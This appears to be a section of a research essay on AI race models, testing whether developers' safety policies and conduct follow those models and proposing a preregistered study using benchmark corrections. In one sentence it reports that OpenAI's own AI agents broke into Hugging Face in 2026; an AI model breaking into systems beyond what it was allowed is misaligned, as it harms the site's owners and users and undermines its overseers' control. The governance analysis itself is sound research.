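| Quantity in the model | Observable stand-in | Predicted direction | Models that predict otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | Developers within six months of the best system | More rivals, less safety effort (Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan predicts faster racing) | Armstrong's own model, with private information and a high $\mu$ |
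| Enmity | What a developer would lose if a given rival won, judged from contracts, shared ownership and nationality | More enmity, less safety effort (Armstrong, Emery-Xu and colleagues) | None of these |
| Lead | Months between the leader and the next developer reaching the same test score | Longer lead, more safety effort by the leader (Armstrong) | *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if enmity is high |
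| Knowledge of rivals | Published test results and progress reports | More knowledge, less safety effort (Armstrong, if enmity and $\mu$ are high) | Emery-Xu, unless the race is highly decisive; Fudenberg and Koh |
| Decisiveness | How often the developer with the most computing power has the best system | More decisive, less safety effort (Emery-Xu) | None of these |
| Nearness of the prize | Developers' own forecasts | Nearer prize, less safety effort (Han and colleagues) | None of these |
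| Perceived danger | Developers' published risk assessments | More danger, more safety effort (Han, Fudenberg and Koh) | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*; little response in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* |
| Resources per developer | Computing power and staff | More resources, more safety effort if rivals are few (Bueno de Mesquita) | The same model, if rivals are many |
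| A rival's restraint | A pause that others can verify | Others slow down too (UChicago Harris) | Gan |

Safety effort also needs a proxy, such as the share of computing power used for safety research or the number of weeks a developer tests a system before release. Neither is equivalent to $s$ in the 2013 model, which represents both safety effort and the probability of avoiding a disaster. A developer could double its testing and still have a falling $s$ if systems become more dangerous each year, or halve the weeks of testing with no loss of safety if testing gets faster.

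The missing values of enmity and $\mu$ also make it hard to say how far a developer's conduct is from a model's predictions. A researcher can still estimate how strongly safety effort responds to, say, the length of the lead, and check whether that response grew after the developer adopted the model. The rows where models disagree are the most useful for this. Every model that covers enmity predicts less safety effort as enmity rises, as would common sense, so that pattern can't show which model a developer has been using, if any. If one developer began to hide its progress after its strategists read Armstrong and colleagues, and another began to publish its progress after its strategists relied on Fudenberg and Koh, that would be much better evidence of which model each was using.

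### Models as warnings

People mostly publish AI race models to stop the race, whereas traders used the Black–Scholes formula to make money. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. If developers took this advice, the model would be counterperformative, because it would have helped to prevent what it predicts.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, went further and used the 2013 model to design a remedy. Developers would pledge to give a fraction $\tau$ of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because the losers care about those causes too. If $d$ measures how bad it is for a developer to see the money go to the causes, on the same scale as enmity, the pledge reduces enmity to

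$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

If the teams in the earlier race, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, pledge half the prize to causes with a $d$ of 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With public information, the leader's safety level rises from 0.30 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 52%.

A researcher running a convergence test could easily misread this, because the result depends on which value of enmity they use. With the original value of 1, the model still predicts a safety level of 0.30, which is now 0.18 too low, so the model looks counterperformative. With the updated value of 0.625, it predicts 0.48 and fits perfectly. Both results are correct, because the pledge moved the developers away from the original forecast but they still respond to their lead exactly as the model predicts. A researcher needs the original value to judge whether the warning worked and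 the updated value to judge whether the model still describes how developers choose.

A warning can also backfire. Bova and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase "AI race" because they take seriously the concern that such talk encourages one. This concern fits the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that believes its rival will race has good reason to race too. A developer could also take the wrong lesson from Armstrong and colleagues and conceal its progress for the sake of safety, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it harder for both sides to hold back. The researcher therefore needs to know whether a developer that read a race model took from it a reason to cooperate, a reason for secrecy or a forecast that its rivals would cut corners.

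## Testing the conduct of AI developers and states

Developers rarely disclose what their strategists have read, so nobody can date their use of a race model the way one might date a trader's purchase of Black's sheets. But the largest developers publish safety policies and date each version. Some now make a developer's safety duties depend on what its rivals do. That dependence is the core of a race model, so the first version to include it gives a rough date of adoption.

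### Dating adoption from safety policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most explicit race argument. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take regardless of other companies, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

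Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a forecast about its rivals. A race model could influence a developer in this way. But "collective action problem" is a common term in economics, and anyone who has watched companies compete could have made the same forecast without a formal model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, sets out what the company will do in three situations:

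| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
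| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the 2013 model with public information, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The margin relief in Chicago is still stronger evidence because it used a number calculated from the formula, while Anthropic doesn't define how many months make a lead significant.

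The first two commitments also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February, so researchers can't treat it as fixed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came ten months before version 3.0, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system with weaker ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

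Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a rival releases a dangerous system at 30. OpenAI could lower its requirement to just above 30. Two developers that both had this clause and started at 80 couldn't push each other lower, because neither could go below the other. The clause allows a decline only after a developer without such a rule has gone lower first. OpenAI would have to announce the change, which would give researchers a dated event to study.

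Google's wording has changed in a less obvious direction. The company once stated that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* omits this from the corresponding paragraph. But in the April 2026 version, Google considers other public models when deciding whether it can release a model that people might misuse. It reasons that another model probably adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. Google does not apply this reasoning to release safeguards for models that could automate AI research, though it may use other developers' security as a standard for both kinds of model.

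Google's reasoning is that precautions do less good because a criminal can use another company's model instead. This differs from a race model, in which precautions reduce a developer's chance of winning, because even a developer with no interest in winning could accept it. OpenAI also discusses its clause under the heading "Marginal risk", although it mentions a "race to the bottom" too. Of the three policies, only Anthropic's rests mainly on a race argument.

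| In force by | Developer | How its duties depend on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may revise key commitments if others don't follow similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It won't commit alone to what it recommends for the industry |
| April 2026 | Google | It considers the safeguards on other public models when judging the risk of misuse |

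The 2023 entry comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which one of the people responsible for Anthropic's rewrite explains that the policy had always warned of such revisions. A commenter replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter seems right about how most people would have read it. But if Anthropic's staff knew all along that the promise could lapse, they could have acted on it from 2023. A convergence test should therefore use both dates and report whether the result changes.

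Anthropic also had a reason for the rewrite that didn't involve rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, a model that reached a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The timing fits this explanation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached it. The new policy took effect two weeks later.

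### What researchers can measure

Public evidence on safety effort consists mostly of isolated facts:

| Measure | What is known | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Reports that OpenAI shortened its reviews after GPT-4 | Days of testing for each release, counted from the same starting point |
| Time between releases | Release dates | A fixed rule for which releases count |
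| Safety spending | OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20% | Yearly figures from several developers |
| Published evaluations | Anthropic's schedule for assessments, with its changes since 2023 | A measure of how thorough the assessments were |
| Outside assessment | Four organisations began work inside OpenAI in November 2026 | The same information for other developers, and for earlier years |

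The Decoder, a news site, included the reports about testing time in its coverage of OpenAI's 2025 framework. The reports suggest less safety effort, but testing time per release can mislead when releases become more frequent. If a developer switches from one release a year with eight weeks of testing to monthly releases with one week each, testing time per release falls by seven-eighths, while the yearly total rises from eight weeks to 12. Neither figure alone shows whether the developer has become more careful, so a test should specify both.

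Release intervals have a similar problem, because a company can put a new version number on a small update. Under its framework, Google assesses dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model, and reassesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier judgement. Researchers could apply one such rule to every developer and count only the releases that need an assessment.

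The monitoring figure comes from *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the overhead applies to everything OpenAI runs, monitoring reduces the work a fixed stock of chips can do by about 17%. That is a lot for a racing developer to give up. But the figure covers only monitoring, at one company and at one time, so it can't show whether total safety spending has risen.

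Counting a developer's assessments can easily give a misleading measure of its safety effort, as Anthropic's schedule shows. In October 2024, the company extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six. A researcher who counts assessments would record this as a halving of safety effort. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also disclosed that its latest assessments had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A series of assessment dates would show the delay but not the missing techniques, which matter much more for safety.

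Laws can also lead developers to publish more safety documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. The document serves as its safety framework under a California law and as a public summary under a European code of practice. A rise in published safety documents after such rules take effect is therefore poor evidence that developers have stopped racing.

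Outside assessors may eventually provide the best data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. If these groups recorded the testing time and computing power that each release received, researchers wouldn't have to reconstruct them from press reports. But these records would start only in late 2026, after OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals.

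### The record in 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is the clearest sign of movement toward the race models, because a developer that expects careless rivals has decided that it would lose too much by being careful alone. But the rewrite changes only what Anthropic has promised. To find out whether its conduct changed too, researchers could apply the old policy to each model that Anthropic has built since February 2026. If the old policy would have required a delay and Anthropic went ahead, its safety effort has measurably fallen. If the old policy would have allowed every model, the rewrite hasn't yet changed Anthropic's conduct.

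Investment in AI has also risen, but strong demand could explain that without a race. Other conduct is evidence against a race. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it is pacing its development, has paused internal training and has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its training during the year.

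These pauses don't refute the race models. Several of those models predict more caution when danger becomes more obvious, and the pauses came in a year when OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's 2025 framework also required it to halt development of a system at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it could have paused to follow that rule, without considering its rivals.

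The pause allows a test of whether one developer's restraint slows its rivals, a point on which race models disagree. Researchers could compare rivals' testing times and release dates in the six months before and after September 2026. But rivals may have slowed down because the Hugging Face breach alarmed them too, rather than because OpenAI paused. The best comparison group would be developers whose systems faced the same danger but who learned about OpenAI's pause late, though there may not be any in such a closely watched industry.

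On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна describes the proposal in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it"). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems well enough. The rule would apply to everyone, so careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage.

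OpenAI and Anthropic both say that competition penalises a developer that is careful when others aren't. Anthropic used this to justify withdrawing a promise, and OpenAI used it to justify asking for a common rule, although Anthropic also recommends regulation of the whole industry. Counting how often developers mention a race therefore can't show whether race models are becoming true because people use them. The people who code the documents need to record what each developer proposes to do about the race.

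The public calls for restraint may also require little sacrifice from developers. A developer that is ahead would benefit from a limit that stops others from catching up, and one that is behind would benefit from a limit on the leader. Accepting a delay while rivals continue is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, but an outside estimate of the harm would be more convincing.

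### Export controls, strategies and talks

Trade restrictions and public investment are the obvious measures of racing by states. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a series of moves by the United States and China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. In July 2025, the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*.

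The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, nearly three years before the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused them. Officials had talked about competition with China before the controls, so the strategy's title doesn't show when that idea arose. A researcher would need the memos and analyses that officials used when they drafted the controls.

China's fund is also weak evidence of a response to American policy. It was the third round of state investment in chips in ten years, and the first two, in 2014 and 2019, came before the controls of 2022. A fair test would compare the size of the third round with the size expected from earlier growth, but two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend.

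The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. This looks like a move away from racing, but it might leave safety effort unchanged or make it easier for each side to learn how far ahead the other is. The race models give conflicting results on whether such knowledge makes a race safer. A useful measure would be whether either government accepts a limit that it can't drop when the other starts to catch up or pull ahead.

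No statistical test can settle the matter with two states, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. The evidence has to come from documents. The equivalent of Chicago's margin rule would be an export control or a budget that contains a number calculated with a race model, such as the smallest lead that would allow a delay for safety. A general statement that the country must stay ahead wouldn't be enough, since a government could reach that view without a model.

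### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could be dangerous in itself, by encouraging people to cut corners on safety and by helping to bring about a real race. Werner applies the claim more directly to states, arguing that American companies began to present AI as a contest with China and that this creates a "self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". The companies' message is meant for officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If they believe that whoever falls behind will remain subordinate permanently, they have a reason to do whatever it takes to catch up. Their efforts then seem to confirm the companies' warning.

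Her account suggests that talk of a race can influence even people who don't believe there is one. She thinks rivalry with China is about the only argument that still wins both American parties' support for large public investments. An official who doubts that AI is a race might still use the argument to get money for data centres, which would then speed up development. Researchers could trace this influence through budget requests.

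The reply is that incentives are enough to explain the race. A government that loses access to foreign chips has a good reason to make its own, even if its leaders never hear a speech about an AI race. Richardson fitted his equations to an arms race that happened before he wrote them, so they could not have caused it. In most race models, the payoffs lead rivals to cut safety without anyone having to persuade them that they are racing.

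Werner's own evidence gives this reply some support. In the early writings of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, she finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. By her account, the industry's public message turned toward rivalry between nations only in the two years or so before August 2024, so the belief came before the rhetoric in at least these two cases. She also writes that China's chances of catching up depend much more on talent, chips and published research than on how Americans describe AI.

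Grace suggests that a mistaken belief in a race could still do damage, because people who hold it may assume that their rivals can't be persuaded to slow down and give up on coordination. If so, the developers that talk most about a race would be expected to put the least effort into agreements. But Anthropic and OpenAI both warn about competition and ask for common standards, which counts against a simple version of this claim.

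The incentives reply is probably right that developers and states would compete without the rhetoric, but it doesn't settle how hard they would compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is in a middle range, what a firm hears about its rival could determine whether it races. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI's danger falls in that range, which nobody can measure yet.

### Changing the perceived lead

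A developer whose lead shrinks from six months to two has a reason to hurry even if nobody there has heard of a race model. To separate the effect of beliefs about the race from the effect of the race itself, researchers need events that change the perceived lead but not the actual one.

Corrections to published tests are a promising source of evidence on whether developers react to the published results. Suppose a leaderboard puts developer A six months ahead of developer B, then the publisher finds errors in the answer key and corrects the lead to two months. Neither developer's systems have changed, so if A shortens its safety testing soon afterwards, it is probably reacting to what it now believes about its lead.

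Such a reaction still wouldn't show that a race model had influenced A, because ordinary competitors act on their beliefs too. The model's influence is whatever adoption adds to that ordinary reaction. In symbols, the change in safety effort after a correction is

$$\Delta E = c + \gamma\,\Delta P + \beta A\,\Delta P + u$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the change in the perceived lead, $A$ is 1 if the developer had adopted a race model by then and 0 if not, $c$ is any change that affects every developer, and $u$ is what remains. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how any competitor responds, and $\beta$ measures how much more strongly adopters respond.

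For example, suppose that corrections cut several developers' perceived leads by four months. Developers that haven't adopted a race model shorten their testing by one week, while adopters shorten theirs by three. If $c$ is zero, $\gamma$ is a quarter of a week per month of lead and $\beta$ is half a week per month. For $\beta$ to show the effect of adoption, the adopters must also have reacted like the others before they adopted. If they already shortened their testing by three weeks after similar corrections, they only wrote their existing practice into the policy clause.

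A correction that makes B's scores look better may also lead customers to switch to B, which gives A a commercial reason to hurry. Researchers can reduce this problem by using tests that developers watch closely but most customers ignore, and by leaving out corrections that visibly affect sales.

The best historical case is the imaginary Soviet missile lead of the 1950s. American estimates of the Soviet force fell sharply in 1961, after satellites photographed launch sites, although the Soviet Union hadn't scrapped its missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken belief may have helped start the build-up, but the build-up evidently continued without it. Contracts, rivalry between the armed services, or fear of what the Soviet Union would build next could have sustained it.

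AI provides a less clean case. In August 2024, Werner put China about a year behind the United States. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 that made the gap look much smaller, and the share prices of American chip companies fell sharply. But DeepSeek also published the model and an account of how it was trained, which helped other developers in both countries. The release changed the real lead as well as the perceived one, so either change could explain a rush that followed.

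### A test to register now

The following plan would let researchers detect a fairly large effect among developers. They should register the plan before January 2027 so they can't choose the measures after seeing the results.

1. **Actors.** Start with the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first of which piloted its policy in September 2023. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems.
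2. **Adoption.** Two people who haven't seen the data on conduct read every version of every policy. They record the first in which a safety duty depends on rivals' safety measures or on the developer's lead. They also note whether the stated reason is a race or the marginal risk, and the main analysis counts only the first. Earlier warnings, such as Anthropic's in 2023, give an alternative date.
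3. **Measures.** The main measure is the number of days outside testers have a model before its release. Secondary measures are total testing days per year, the interval between releases that need a new assessment, and the share of computing power spent on safety.
4. **Events.** Use every correction to a listed test that changes a developer's estimated lead by at least two months. Exclude any correction that comes within two weeks of a new release by that developer or its nearest rival.
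5. **Comparison groups.** Compare adopters with developers that haven't yet adopted. As a placebo, look at developers whose estimated lead the correction didn't change.
6. **Dates.** Use releases from September 2023 to December 2026 as the historical record, and collect new data from January 2027 to December 2028. Publish the results by June 2029, whatever they show.
7. **Prediction.** After adoption, a four-month fall in the perceived lead should shorten an adopter's testing by at least three weeks more than a non-adopter's. This difference should be absent before adoption.

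The prediction comes from the 2013 model with public information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts the opposite when enmity is high, so the direction of any effect can help show which model, if either, describes the adopters' behaviour.

The three-week threshold is close to the margin of error such a study would have. Suppose testing time normally varies by about three weeks from release to release, and researchers have 16 releases in each of four groups: adopters before and after adoption, and non-adopters over the same two periods. If the releases are independent, the margin of error for the effect is about 2.9 weeks. Releases from the same developer probably aren't independent, so the real margin would be wider, and many plausible effects would be too small to detect.

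The main comparison also needs at least four adopters and about as many non-adopters. If only developers that make race arguments count as adopters, Anthropic may be the only one. Including developers that cite marginal risk raises the number to at least three but weakens the link to race models. If the coders can't find enough adopters by the end of 2028, researchers should report the cases individually and leave out the p-value.

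| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Adopters and non-adopters react equally to corrections | Against performativity, because ordinary competition explains the reaction |
| Developers react to real changes in the lead but ignore corrections | Against an effect through beliefs about the lead |
| Adopters reacted just as strongly before adoption | Against performativity, because the policy described existing conduct |
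| Developers with no change in their lead react as much as the others | Against the test itself, because something else happened at the same time |
| Adopters react more strongly after adoption, in the predicted direction | Consistent with Barnesian performativity |
| Adopters' testing moves away from the original prediction after adoption | Consistent with counterperformativity, as when a warning works |

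Neither of the last two results would be sufficient without evidence of a causal route. A developer could adopt a clause about rivals just as its investors become less patient, and pressure from investors, rather than the clause, could then be the reason for shorter testing. Internal documents would help to distinguish these causes. They might show that staff shortened a test because they had concluded from a race analysis that their lead was too small, or because they wanted to meet a sales target.

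Outsiders seldom see such documents. A review of the latest Google framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's embedded assessors may be better placed, since their protocols include discussions with employees. They could ask who decided how long to test a model, what estimate of the lead that person used, and which analysis linked the two. They would have to ask before a later incident or a new policy changes how people remember the decision.
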